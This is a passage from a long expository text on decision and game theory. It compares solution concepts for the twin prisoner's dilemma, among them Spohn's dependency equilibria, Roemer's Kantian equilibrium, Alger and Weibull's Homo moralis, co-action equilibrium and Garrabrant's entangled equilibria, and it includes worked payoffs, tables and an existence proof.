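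Spohn finds the prisoner's dilemma harder, and discusses it in a dialogue between himself and a sceptic. The sceptic objects that a prisoner in her cell is free to break the connection and would gain by doing so. Spohn's spokesman calls this the hardest question of all. In the toxin puzzle, a person who isn't fully committed loses the money herself, whereas a prisoner who breaks her commitment seems to harm only her partner. He suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational to break. He then retreats to the claim that one may represent the players as entangled, and that cooperation is rational if the entanglement survives any later reconsideration.

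That is a large assumption to make about two criminals. It is more plausible for exact copies, because any reconsideration that led one to defect would lead the other to defect too. But this defense relies more on the copies being alike, as the symmetry argument does, than on their shared past.

Spohn agrees with the conclusion of Davis's symmetry argument but objects that the argument applies only to symmetric situations and doesn't exclude mutual defection, in which the players also act alike. His own definition allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria, so he needs a further rule to conclude that the players should cooperate. The rule is that rational players choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma this rule selects mutual cooperation, which gives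 each player at least as much as any other dependency equilibrium.

#### Too many equilibria

In most games the rule has to choose among many more equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, whereas its dependency equilibria come from a high-dimensional set. Some of these are bad for both players, as Spohn and his co-authors show with the game Hi-Lo, in which both players get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low" and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each believes the other will always do the opposite of what she does. Both then expect to get nothing from either move, so neither has a reason to change, and they are in a dependency equilibrium. Two copies could not be in this position, because they would always make the same choice.

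Some limits do apply. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less in a dependency equilibrium than her security level, the most she can guarantee herself with a single action. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. They also prove that if some combination of actions gives everyone at least as much as a dependency equilibrium does, that combination is a dependency equilibrium too. Individually rational players can therefore always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, if they have the right beliefs. But the theorem allows a great deal. When one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, every division can be a dependency equilibrium. (Embedded equilibria, a later concept for agents that are partly alike, build on Spohn's.)

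Mutual cooperation and mutual defection also pass a test that doesn't use correlated beliefs. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, ask whether each player gets at least as much as she could if the other always gave a best response to her strategy. The best response in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so she could get at most 1. Mutual cooperation gives her 2 and mutual defection gives her 1. Rong and Halpern then favour the outcome that exceeds this benchmark by the most, which is mutual cooperation. They motivate the test by noting that a player who departs from cooperation may provoke the other into best-responding later. That makes more sense for people who meet again than for copies who move once, simultaneously.

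### Kantian equilibrium

In *How we cooperate … perhaps* (2015), the economist John Roemer describes Nash's players as "autarchic" because each treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. He proposes that players in a symmetric game should instead ask which action they would most like everyone to take, a question that does not start from their beliefs about each other. He names the idea after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only as one could want everybody to act.

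In the simple form, a strategy x is a Kantian equilibrium if

V(x, x) ≥ V(y, y) for every strategy y,

where V is a player's payoff when she uses the first strategy and the other uses the second. The option set is the diagonal. With the standard payoffs and mixed strategies, the payoff on the diagonal is 1 + p, so the only simple Kantian equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. Mutual defection fails, and no further rule for choosing between equilibria is needed.

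#### Changing in the same proportion

The simple form suits symmetric games. Roemer's earlier version was meant for players who differ, such as fishers who share a lake but have different skills. In Roemer (2010), *Kantian Equilibrium*, the strategies are contributions, and a set of contributions is an equilibrium if no player would like everyone's contribution to be multiplied by the same factor. Each player's option set therefore depends on the players' current contributions. If they contribute (2, 4), it includes (1, 2) and (3, 6) but not (3, 3).

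Suppose that the contributions in the prisoner's dilemma are the probabilities of cooperating, p and q. If both players multiply theirs by k, the first player gets

1 + k(2q − p),

and the second gets 1 + k(2p − q). If neither probability has reached 1 and at least one is above zero, at least one player would like a larger k, because 2q − p and 2p − q add up to p + q. Such pairs fail. Once somebody cooperates with certainty, the players can only scale down. Neither wants to if the other player cooperates at least half the time. Mutual cooperation therefore passes, but so does a pair in which one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time. The first then gets 1 and the second 2.5.

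Mutual defection also passes, but only because any multiple of zero is zero, so the players have no alternative to compare it with. Roemer acknowledges this exception to his general result that Kantian equilibria are efficient. He also has an additive version, in which everyone changes their contribution by the same amount. Mutual defection fails that test, since raising both players' probabilities of cooperating from 0 to 1 raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2.

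The result also depends on how one describes the strategies. Suppose the players scale their probabilities of defecting, d and e, instead of their probabilities of cooperating. The first player's payoff is 2 + k(d − 2e), and the second's is 2 + k(e − 2d). Unless d and e are both zero, at least one player would like both players to scale down, which is always possible. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Mutual defection is no longer one, although the moves and payoffs are the same.

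*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) studies this difference from Nash equilibrium in general. Relabelling strategies does not change a game's Nash equilibria, because each player can still make the same unilateral changes. But it can alter what counts as a proportional change by everyone. Players may even have opposite interests in the choice of scale. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) gives an example in which two people have the same preferences but different starting wealth, and each favours a different one of several natural ways to measure their contributions.

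The choice of scale is a problem only when the players or their positions differ. A perfect copy does exactly what the player does, so the relevant joint change is for both to adopt the same strategy, whichever scale is used, and the simple form is enough.

#### Rationality or morality

Roemer presents Kantian reasoning as a way for self-interested people to optimise. His cooperators have ordinary preferences and need not care about each other. For example, two people may build a house together because each wants somewhere to live. He quotes the saying that "we all hang together or we all hang separately", which appeals to self-interest in a shared situation. He also thinks economists have overcomplicated cooperation by explaining it as the Nash equilibrium of some elaborate game, and he compares such explanations to Ptolemy's astronomy.

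But a shared interest in the result doesn't give each person a reason to do her part. She may know which action she would most like everyone to take, yet prefer that only the others take it. To have a reason to do her part, she must either believe that the others' choices will match hers or commit to acting only as she would want others to act. According to Spohn and his co-authors, Roemer's later work describes Kantian optimising as following a "quasi-moral norm", which is closer to a commitment.

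A player facing an exact copy is right to believe that both will choose alike. When she asks what she would like both to do, she is comparing the only two outcomes that can occur. Her reasons can be entirely selfish, though she still has to reject the causal theorist's view that she should hold the copy's move fixed. With strangers, the question of what she would like both to do is less relevant to what will happen, and Kantian reasoning is easier to defend as morality than as a way to get more for oneself. Spohn and his co-authors class Kantian equilibria as special cases of dependency equilibria and see no need for the moral interpretation. Their view relies on attributing suitable beliefs to the players, so it doesn't help a player who lacks them.

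### Homo moralis and Hamilton's rule

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull made the Kantian motive a matter of degree in 2013. The person they call *Homo moralis* cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. If she uses strategy x and the other uses y, she maximises

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x),

where π is the ordinary payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At κ = 0 she is selfish in the usual sense. At κ = 1 she considers only the diagonal, as in Roemer's simple form.

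With the standard payoffs, this becomes

(1 − κ)(1 − p + 2q) + κ(1 + p).

Raising p by one unit lowers the first part of her payoff by 1 and raises the second part by 1. The weighted total changes by −(1 − κ) + κ, or 2κ − 1. If κ is above one half, she should cooperate whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. If κ is below one half, she should defect, and at exactly one half she is indifferent.

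Formally, *Homo moralis* has the same options as a player in Nash equilibrium. When she considers a change, the other player's actual strategy y stays fixed, and imagining that he copies her affects only how much she values each option. She therefore treats a stranger and an exact copy alike. If κ is 0.4, she defects even against a copy, and if κ is 0.6, she cooperates even with someone she knows will defect. In this game, κ has the same threshold for cooperation as the degree of entanglement δ, but δ describes what a player expects and κ describes what she values. The entangled equilibria of 2016 and *Homo moralis* share a condition on small changes in strategy.

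Alger and Weibull also had an evolutionary argument for these preferences. They asked which preferences would survive evolution if people can't see each other's preferences and tend to meet others of their own type. They found that *Homo moralis* resists invasion by other types when κ equals the degree of this tendency, which they call assortativity. The surviving preferences are selfish if people meet at random, and more moral the more often people meet their own type.

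This connects the argument with biology. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative if

r·b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r measures how closely they are related. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Selection therefore favours cooperation if r is above one half. The condition for *Homo moralis*, in any game with a fixed cost and benefit of this kind, is κb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with κ in place of r. Full siblings, for whom r is 1/2, are exactly at the threshold, while identical twins, for whom r is 1, are well above it.

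The match concerns what evolution favours and doesn't show that a selfish twin has a reason to cooperate. Binmore, for example, accepted the twins' reasoning for inherited behaviour and fitness but rejected it for individual players.

An altruist who gives the other's payoff a weight above one half also cooperates in this prisoner's dilemma, so her choice there doesn't distinguish her from *Homo moralis*. The two can behave differently in Hi-Lo, where each player gets 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both are choosing "low". An altruist won't switch alone, because both would then get nothing. *Homo moralis* values staying at 1 and switching at 2κ, because she gives weight κ to what would happen if both players acted alike. She therefore switches if κ is above one half, even though the immediate result is worse for both.

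### Co-action equilibrium and mixed strategies

Sasidevan and Sinha return to rational players who each expect the other to reason as they do. In their co-action equilibrium, each player chooses the probability of cooperating that gives her the highest expected payoff if the other independently uses the same probability. That payoff is

W(p) = p²(R + P − T − S) + p(T + S − 2P) + P.

The option set is again the diagonal, where both players use the same strategy, and it includes mixed strategies. In a game with two moves, this gives the same answer as Roemer's simple form when the strategies are probabilities. With the standard payoffs, W is 1 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so both players cooperate with certainty.

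The answer changes if the reward for defecting alone is large, as in the earlier example with T = 5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who holds the other's move fixed should still defect, and one who compares only the two matching outcomes should still cooperate. If she compares all the shared probabilities, her payoff is

W(p) = 1 + 3p − 2p².

If both players independently cooperate with probability p, each player's expected payoff changes with p at the rate 3 − 4p, so it is highest at p = 3/4. At that probability, both cooperate 9 times in 16, both defect once in 16, and each defects alone 3 times in 16. The average payoff is (9·2 + 1·1 + 3·5 + 3·0)/16, or 2.125.

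| What a player compares | Recommended choice | Payoff to each if both follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Her two moves, with the other's move fixed | Defect | 1 |
| The two outcomes with matching moves | Cooperate | 2 |
| All shared probabilities, with independent draws | Cooperate with probability 3/4 | 2.125 |

Mixing raises the expected payoff only because the copies sometimes make different moves, so they must make their random draws independently. If they are programs that use the same sequence of random numbers, they will always make the same move. The expected payoff for each is then 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is highest when they always cooperate.

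Suppose that the copies share their random draws with probability s and otherwise draw independently. The best probability of cooperating is then (3 − 2s)/(4 − 4s), which rises from 3/4 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1/2 and stays at 1 for higher s. A player therefore needs to know whether her copy shares her source of randomness as well as her reasoning. Both would do better still, averaging 2.5 each, if exactly one of them defected and each was equally likely to be the defector, but copies in identical positions have no way to determine which of them should defect.

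As T grows, the best shared probability of cooperating falls towards one half but never below it. Sasidevan and Sinha say that, as far as they know, their solution concept is the first to allow probabilistic cooperation in a single round, but Spohn's equilibria already allowed it. Sasidevan and Sinha also claim that a co-action equilibrium is always unique. This is true of the games they analyse, but not when two drivers must both keep left or both keep right. In that case, p = 0 and p = 1 are equally good, and the concept alone doesn't determine which the drivers should choose.

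They defend co-action by arguing that Nash's approach is inconsistent, because it assumes that both players are equally rational and then lets one of them change strategy alone. This charge goes too far, since Nash's test is compatible with both players reaching the same answer. Binmore's complaint about restricting the players to the diagonal also still applies to their approach. They say players can still reach every outcome in the payoff table, and the players' moves can differ under mixed strategies, but both players must still use the same probabilities.

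Their concept also applies when only some of the players in a game are alike. Players who regard each other as similar can form a group, in which each expects the others to use her strategy. Each group treats the other groups' strategies as fixed, as individual players do in a Nash equilibrium. Two pairs of copies could cooperate within each pair and defect against the other pair, if the players could tell whom they were facing.

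Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games*, use very small changes in strategy to restate how their comparison differs from Nash's. In Nash's case, a player slightly adjusts her probability of cooperating and calculates the effect with the other player's probability fixed. In the co-action case, she assumes the other player makes exactly the same adjustment. Sasidevan and Sinha suggest that real behaviour may lie between these extremes, but they don't define an equilibrium for a player who expects the other to match only part of her adjustment.

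## Entangled equilibria, 2016

In Nash's theory, a player expects the others to keep their strategies when she changes hers, while in a co-action equilibrium she expects them to copy the change exactly. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a short 2016 forum post by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, defines an equilibrium that covers both cases and everything in between. Garrabrant wanted a version of Nash equilibrium for agents who do not follow causal decision theory. He also wanted twins to cooperate because each believes the other is similar to her, without having to predict each other as players in program games do.

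The idea came mostly from a conversation between Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Jessica Taylor also contributed. Garrabrant called the post sketchy. He had not verified its main claim, that such an equilibrium always exists, and he asked readers to tell him if the concept was already known. The claim is true, and economists already had a closely related concept.

### Small steps and the movement they bring

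The definition uses very small changes in mixed strategies. A player's mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of her moves. A direction describes how she might shift probability between moves. It assigns a number to each move, and the numbers add up to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, she can only shift probability towards cooperation or towards defection.

A direction v is unblocked from a strategy p if she can move at least slightly along it, so that p + εv is still a list of probabilities for some ε above zero. If she is certain to cooperate, the direction towards defection is unblocked and the direction towards cooperation is blocked, because no probability can exceed 1.

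A counterfactual gradient is a linear rule that takes a direction v for her and returns a direction for every player. For her it returns v itself. For each of the others it returns how she expects that player's probabilities to change when she moves hers along v. Because the rule is linear, doubling her step doubles the change she expects, and reversing her step reverses it. In the twin dilemma the rule reduces to one number, the degree of entanglement δ. If she raises her probability of cooperating by ε, she expects the other player's to rise by δε.

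Player i's expectation may depend on what the players are currently doing, so her counterfactual system, Cᵢ, assigns a counterfactual gradient to every profile P. Garrabrant requires this gradient to vary continuously with P.

A profile P is an entangled equilibrium if no player has an unblocked direction that she expects to gain from. In symbols, for every player i and every direction v that is unblocked from her strategy,

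lim (Uᵢ(P + ε·Cᵢ(P)(v)) − Uᵢ(P)) / ε ≤ 0 as ε shrinks to zero.

For two players who cooperate with probabilities p and q, the rate at which the first expects her payoff to change as she raises p is

D₁ = ∂U₁/∂p + δ·∂U₁/∂q.

The first term is the effect of her own step on her payoff with q held fixed. The second is the effect she expects from the other player's movement. In equilibrium, D₁ must be zero if p lies strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0 it may also be negative, since she cannot lower p any further, and at p = 1 it may also be positive.

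Nash's condition is the special case in which a player expects nobody else to change strategy when she changes hers. Her payoff is then linear in her own strategy, so if she could gain by switching fully to another strategy, she would gain proportionally from a small step towards it. If no small step is profitable, no larger unilateral deviation is either. An entangled equilibrium with zero entanglement is therefore just a Nash equilibrium in games with any finite number of players and moves.

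With δ = 1 she expects the other to match every change she makes, which is Roemer's additive Kantian comparison restricted to small changes. (His multiplicative version corresponds to a δ of q/p for the first player and p/q for the second. These ratios are undefined when both players defect, where his test also has nothing to compare.) Players who match each other's changes need not have the same strategy. Take the dilemma with T = 5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, in which the best shared probability of cooperating is 3/4. With δ = 1, each player's D is 3 − 2p − 2q. It is zero at p = q = 3/4, as it should be, but also at every other pair that adds up to 3/2, such as p = 1 and q = 1/2. The definition only concerns how players change their strategies, so applying it to exact copies requires the added assumption that they start from the same one.

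### Cooperation at two-thirds entanglement

Garrabrant's first example is the twin dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each player believes, but is not completely sure, that the other's way of deciding is entangled with her own. She therefore expects that if she raises her probability of cooperating by ε, the other's will rise by 2ε/3, whatever the two starting probabilities are.

Her payoff is 1 − p + 2q, so a small step changes it by

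−ε + 2δε = (2δ − 1)ε,

which is ε/3 when δ is 2/3. If she raises p by 0.03, for instance, her own extra cooperation costs her 0.03. She expects q to rise by 0.02, which is worth 0.04 to her, and she comes out 0.01 ahead.

This is true at every profile, because neither p nor q appears in the expression. As long as a player's probability of cooperating is below 1, she expects to gain by raising it. When both players cooperate with certainty, each can only lower her probability, which would reduce her expected payoff by ε/3, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium because each player expects that if she became slightly more likely to cooperate, the other would too, by enough to leave her better off.

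The result depends only on whether δ is below, at, or above one half. Below one half, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. At exactly one half, a player expects neither to gain nor to lose by changing strategy, so every profile is an equilibrium. Evidential decision theory has the same threshold with these payoffs.

With more players, the others' expected movements add up. Suppose there are twenty players, and cooperating costs each of them 1 and gives 2 to each of the other nineteen. If one player raises her probability of cooperating by ε, her expected payoff changes by 2ε times the sum of her entanglements δ with the others, minus ε. She therefore does better by cooperating if her entanglement with each of them is more than 1/38. Binmore's objection to voters who reason in this way amounts to setting every δ to zero.

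### Cooperating part of the time

The standard payoffs hide something, because the gain from a step is the same at every profile. In most prisoner's dilemmas it isn't, and intermediate levels of entanglement can then produce intermediate levels of cooperation. Take Hofstadter's payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with the same constant δ for both players. The two parts of D₁ are

∂U₁/∂p = −(1 + q) and ∂U₁/∂q = 4 − p.

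Each unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator. Each unit of the other player's cooperation raises it by 4 if the player defects and by 3 if the player cooperates. As both cooperate more, each player therefore loses more from a further unit of their own cooperation and gains less from a further unit of the other's.

If both use the same probability p, then

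D₁ = −(1 + p) + δ(4 − p) = (4δ − 1) − (1 + δ)p.

At p = 0 this is negative or zero when δ is at most 1/4, so mutual defection is an equilibrium up to that point. At p = 1 it is positive or zero when δ is at least 2/3, and from there on the players cooperate fully. Between the two thresholds, D₁ is zero at

p = (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ).

| Entanglement δ | Shared probability of cooperating | Payoff to each |
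|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.875 | 2.86 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 3 |

With these payoffs, an evidential theorist who compares only cooperating with certainty and defecting with certainty would switch abruptly from defecting to cooperating when the probability of a match passes 5/7 (δ = 3/7). At that level of entanglement, players in the symmetric entangled equilibrium cooperate exactly half the time.

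The same two comparisons give thresholds for any prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if δ is at most (P − S)/(T − P), and mutual cooperation is one if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs, both thresholds are 1/2. In some other dilemmas, the cooperation threshold is lower than the defection threshold, and both outcomes are equilibria when δ is between them.

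Partial cooperation is also less stable than it looks in the table. For any δ between 1/4 and 2/3, the game also has two lopsided equilibria. With δ = 0.6, one of them has the first player always cooperating and the second cooperating two-thirds of the time, which gives the first 2 and the second 3.67. The other swaps the roles. Suppose each player keeps adjusting her probability of cooperating in whichever direction she expects to benefit her, and does so faster when she expects to gain more. If both start at 0.875, they stay there. But if the first starts at 0.90 and the second at 0.85, the first expects to gain by cooperating more and the second by cooperating less, because a player gives up more by cooperating when the other is more likely to cooperate. Their probabilities then move apart until they reach the equilibrium in which the first always cooperates.

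Exact copies cannot drift apart like this, because any change one makes, the other makes too. But their δ would normally be 1, and they would cooperate fully. The middle of the table matters only for players who are partly alike, and the definition does not require their strategies to stay equal.

*Homo moralis*, who gives weight κ to what she would get if the other did as she does, satisfies the same condition for small changes when κ equals δ. Write π₁ for the rate at which a player's payoff changes with her own strategy, and π₂ for the rate at which it changes with the other's. When both players are using the same strategy, a small change in hers alters (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x) at the rate

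(1 − κ)π₁ + κ(π₁ + π₂) = π₁ + κπ₂,

which is D₁ with κ in place of δ. The two players therefore stop at the same shared strategies in the table above. They can part ways over large changes, because *Homo moralis* compares whole strategies and can notice a distant improvement that a test of small steps misses.

### An equilibrium always exists

Garrabrant claimed that every finite game has an entangled equilibrium for every choice of counterfactual systems, but he called his proof a very rough sketch and warned that the claim might be false. His plan was to move each player's strategy in the direction in which she expects to gain most, sliding along the boundary whenever the step would take a probability below zero. If this procedure is continuous, it leaves some profile unmoved, by Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in Euclidean space to itself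 has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) An unmoved profile should be an equilibrium. Continuity is the difficult step, because two nearby starting points can run into different parts of the boundary in a different order.

A simpler proof avoids this by restating the condition:

1. At a profile P, the rate at which player i expects her payoff to change is linear in her direction v. Some vector Fᵢ(P) therefore gives this rate as the inner product Fᵢ(P)·v. It varies continuously with P, because payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities and counterfactual systems are continuous by assumption.
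2. Her unblocked directions are the ones that point from her strategy pᵢ towards some other strategy sᵢ. She has no profitable step if and only if Fᵢ(P)·(sᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0 for every sᵢ.
3. Join the players' vectors into one long vector F(P). Then P is an entangled equilibrium if and only if F(P)·(S − P) ≤ 0 for every profile S. Adding up the players' separate conditions gives the joint one, and choosing an S that differs from P in only one player's strategy gives the separate ones back.

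Mathematicians call the last condition a variational inequality. A theorem of Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia guarantees a solution whenever F is continuous and the set of profiles is compact and convex. Mixed-strategy profiles always form such a set, so Garrabrant's claim is true. *The Hartman-Stampacchia Theorem and the Maximum Displacements of Nonvanishing Continuous Vector-Valued Functions* (Thieu and Yen, 2025) dates the theorem to 1966.

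The original proof used index theory, a part of topology. Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026) describe a shorter proof in *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems*. It uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Garrabrant's sketch does. The proof maps each profile P to the profile nearest to P + F(P). This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point P, which is therefore the profile nearest to P + F(P). No direction from P into the set of profiles can have a positive inner product with F(P), because a small step in that direction would lead to a profile nearer to P + F(P). P therefore solves the inequality.

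The profiles in the twin dilemma can be drawn as points in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical. An arrow at each point shows which way the two players want to move. The theorem guarantees that at some point the arrow either vanishes or pushes straight against the edge. In Garrabrant's first example, every arrow points up and to the right, so the only point where neither player can move further is the corner where both cooperate.

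If the game is symmetric and the players have matching counterfactual systems, one can make the same argument by applying the theorem to a single strategy that they all share. The game therefore has at least one symmetric equilibrium, which is the kind that exact copies need.

If δ is not continuous, the game may have no equilibrium. Suppose a player with the standard payoffs expects full matching (δ = 1) when her probability of cooperating is below one half, and no movement (δ = 0) when it is one half or higher. She wants to raise her probability in the first case and lower it in the second. Since she always wants to change it, there is no equilibrium.

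### When entanglement falls as the players diverge

In Garrabrant's second example, the players have the standard payoffs but expect less of each other the further apart their strategies are. This is sensible, since a large difference in behaviour suggests that they don't reason alike. But their beliefs differ slightly, with δ equal to 1 − (p − q)² for player 1 and 1 − |p − q| for player 2.

A player with the standard payoffs wants to cooperate more if δ is above one half and less if it is below. Player 1 therefore wants to raise p while the gap between the strategies is smaller than 1/√2 (about 0.71), and Player 2 wants to raise q only while the gap is smaller than 1/2.

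| Gap between p and q | Player 1's δ | Player 2's δ | Player 1 wants to | Player 2 wants to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | cooperate more | cooperate more |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.6 | cooperate more | cooperate more |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 | cooperate more | cooperate less |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.2 | cooperate less | cooperate less |

In equilibrium, at least one player uses a pure strategy. If both mixed, both would have to be indifferent, which would require the gap to equal 1/2 and 1/√2 at once.

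Suppose player 1 always cooperates. She is content if the gap is at most 1/√2, so q must be at least 0.29. Player 2 is content at q = 1, where there is no gap, and at q = 1/2, where he is indifferent. At any other q above 0.29 he wants to move. This gives the equilibria (1, 1) and (1, 1/2).

Suppose instead that player 1 always defects, so p = 0. The gap is then q, and she is willing to keep defecting only if q is at least 0.71. But with a gap that large, player 2 wants to cooperate less, and he can, since q is above zero. So no equilibrium has p = 0.

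If player 1 mixes, the gap must be exactly 1/√2. Player 2 then wants to cooperate less, so this is an equilibrium only if he already always defects. That gives (1/√2, 0), which completes Garrabrant's list of three.

| Equilibrium (p, q) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | The players return |
| (1, 1/2) | 1 | 2.5 | The players move away |
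| (1/√2, 0) | 0.29 | 2.41 | The players return |

In the last column, each player is again assumed to adjust in the direction of expected gain. Near (1, 1) the gap is small and both players move back up. At (1, 1/2) player 2 has no incentive to move either way. If q rises slightly above one half, the gap narrows, he expects more in return for cooperating, and he continues up to full cooperation. If q falls slightly below, the gap widens and he continues down. Player 1 keeps cooperating fully until q falls below 0.29, then starts to cooperate less too, and they end at (1/√2, 0).

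That last outcome is hard to accept as rational. Player 1 cooperates about 71% of the time with someone who always defects, and earns 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 on average. She could guarantee herself 1 by defecting, whatever he does. Spohn's dependency equilibria always give each player at least this security level in expectation, but Garrabrant's concept does not.

At (1/√2, 0), the first player's δ is one half, so she expects that lowering p by ε would lower q by ε/2. The ε she would gain by cooperating less equals the ε she expects to lose from the fall in q, so she doesn't change p. But q is already zero and can't fall, so she would gain by lowering p. Garrabrant requires only that the player's own direction be unblocked, and notes that the calculation still gives a value when the other players' directions are blocked.

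One might try to repair this by stopping the other player's expected movement at 0 and at 1. That removes (1/√2, 0) but creates new problems. In the first example, with δ at 2/3, full cooperation by both would no longer be the only equilibrium. Any outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates with some positive probability would also be an equilibrium, since the second player could expect no further cooperation in return for cooperating more often. Other cases would have no equilibrium. Suppose that player 1's δ is 0.6 and player 2's is 0.4, whatever their strategies are. Player 2 defects, so q is 0. Player 1 then wants to cooperate a little whenever p is 0, because she expects this to raise q, and wants to cooperate less whenever p is above 0, because q cannot fall any further.

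When δ is positive, impossible responses arise only if the players' strategies differ, so they don't affect two copies with the same strategy. If both copies cooperate with a probability between 0 and 1, each can raise or lower that probability. If both always cooperate or both always defect, they can change it in only one direction, which is the same for both. In this example, that leaves (1, 1) as the only equilibrium for copies.

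### Conjectural variations and a shared name

A closely related theory in economics is that of conjectural variations, which goes back to the English economist Arthur Bowley in 1924. He considered two producers who each choose how much to make. Each producer's best choice depends on how he thinks the other will respond, so each forms a conjecture about how the other's output varies with his own. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives the modern definition. A conjecture is a function from a player's own decision to the decision she expects from another player, and a set of decisions is a conjectural variations equilibrium if each player's decision is optimal given her conjectures. At an optimum between the extremes, the direct effect of a small change in her decision on her payoff, plus the expected response times its effect on her payoff, equals zero. This is the condition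 D₁ = 0 with the slope of the conjecture in place of δ.

The calculation is nearly the same, but the usual interpretation differs in a way that matters for copies. Economists generally think of the conjecture as a reaction, which makes little sense if both players move once, simultaneously. Some therefore treat these equilibria as shortcuts for the results of a longer game. In 1981, Timothy Bresnahan proposed a stricter version that requires conjectures to be consistent, meaning that they match how the other player would actually respond.

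Consistency in this sense would rule out cooperation in the twin dilemma. With the standard payoffs, a player's D is 2δ − 1 whatever the other does, so her choice depends only on her δ. Neither player reacts to the other, so the only consistent conjecture is δ = 0, and both defect. Garrabrant's players would answer that they don't expect a reaction. They expect the other's strategy to differ if theirs does because both come from similar reasoning, and checking for reactions doesn't test that expectation.

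*Entangled Equilibria for Bimatrix Games* (van Beek and Borm, 2024) uses the name "entangled equilibrium" for an unrelated concept, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that only some Nash equilibria satisfy. In its model, a system carries out the players' chosen actions, but with a small probability it blocks that combination and picks one of the others at random. The players are entangled in the sense that an error affects all of them at once. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the refinement selects mutual defection.

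### Where the expected movement comes from

Garrabrant's counterfactual gradient represents how much a player expects the others to move, but he doesn't say how she should form that expectation. His description of the first example suggests that it could come from uncertainty about whether the other player is a copy. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he is an exact copy and that he is otherwise an unrelated stranger, her δ is 2/3. *Appendix*, a companion to an essay on superrational cooperation, considers a player in this position, Alice, and weights her payoffs by the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does. In a two-player game, a two-thirds chance of a perfect match is worth the same to her as a certain match of two-thirds, because her expected payoff depends only on the average of Bob's possible probabilities of cooperating.

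Under functional decision theory, δ = 1 if the other player is known to be an exact copy. Interpreting δ evidentially takes more care, because δ concerns strategies and evidential decision theory usually evaluates acts. Suppose two copies have both settled on cooperating with probability 1/2 and draw their moves independently. Once a player knows this, the move she draws is no evidence about the other's move, and a joint distribution over their moves, such as Spohn uses, would show no correlation. But she can still think that if she had settled on 0.6, the other would have too, which makes δ equal to 1. For her choice of probability to count as evidence in Garrabrant's sense, it must be informative, and she must make it before she knows what it will be.

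Garrabrant places few limits on what a player may expect. A commenter on *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests that counterfactual systems should also be involutive. In differential geometry, this means that small steps fit together into a surface. What a player expects the others to do after a large change would then not depend on the order of the small changes that led to it. The commenter adds that the condition is trivial in games with two strategies. In such a game she can only move along one line, so the prisoner's dilemma can't help us judge whether the requirement is a good one.

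He also lets the players hold different gradients, as they do in his second example, and both players can still be correct. Across many pairs of partly similar players, the second player's probability of cooperating might vary more from pair to pair than the first's. A given difference in the first player's probability would then predict a larger difference in the second's than the other way round. If each δ is the slope of the best straight-line prediction, their product is the square of the correlation between the two strategies, so the two values must have the same sign and cannot both be above 1.

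The definition does not require a player's expectations to be accurate. For the earlier players with constant values of 0.6 and 0.4, if expected movements are not stopped at 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is for the first to cooperate and the second to defect, which gives them 0 and 3. The first player's expectations make her strategy stable even if the second is a stranger whose behaviour has nothing to do with hers. A player who wrongly takes strangers for copies will lose to them every time and still be in equilibrium under this definition.

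Exact copies, at least, can't disagree about δ. Each arrives at her gradient by the same reasoning from the same information, so if one expects to be matched, the other does too. But they may agree on any value. If both are causal decision theorists, each can be certain that her copy will choose as she does and still set δ at zero. Both then defect, which is an entangled equilibrium for them. Garrabrant's definition can therefore describe either side of the dispute over twins, and the two sides differ only in the value of δ. A player needs a reason from outside the definition to choose 1 rather than 0.

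## Equilibria for agents that are partly alike

Garrabrant's players test only small changes in strategy, and his definition leaves open where their degree of entanglement δ comes from. In a later theory, Kundu and colleagues also use a single number for how alike two players are, but their players consider changes of every size. In another, presented in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues derive the link between players from what each believes about herself and the others.

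### Joining a change with probability b

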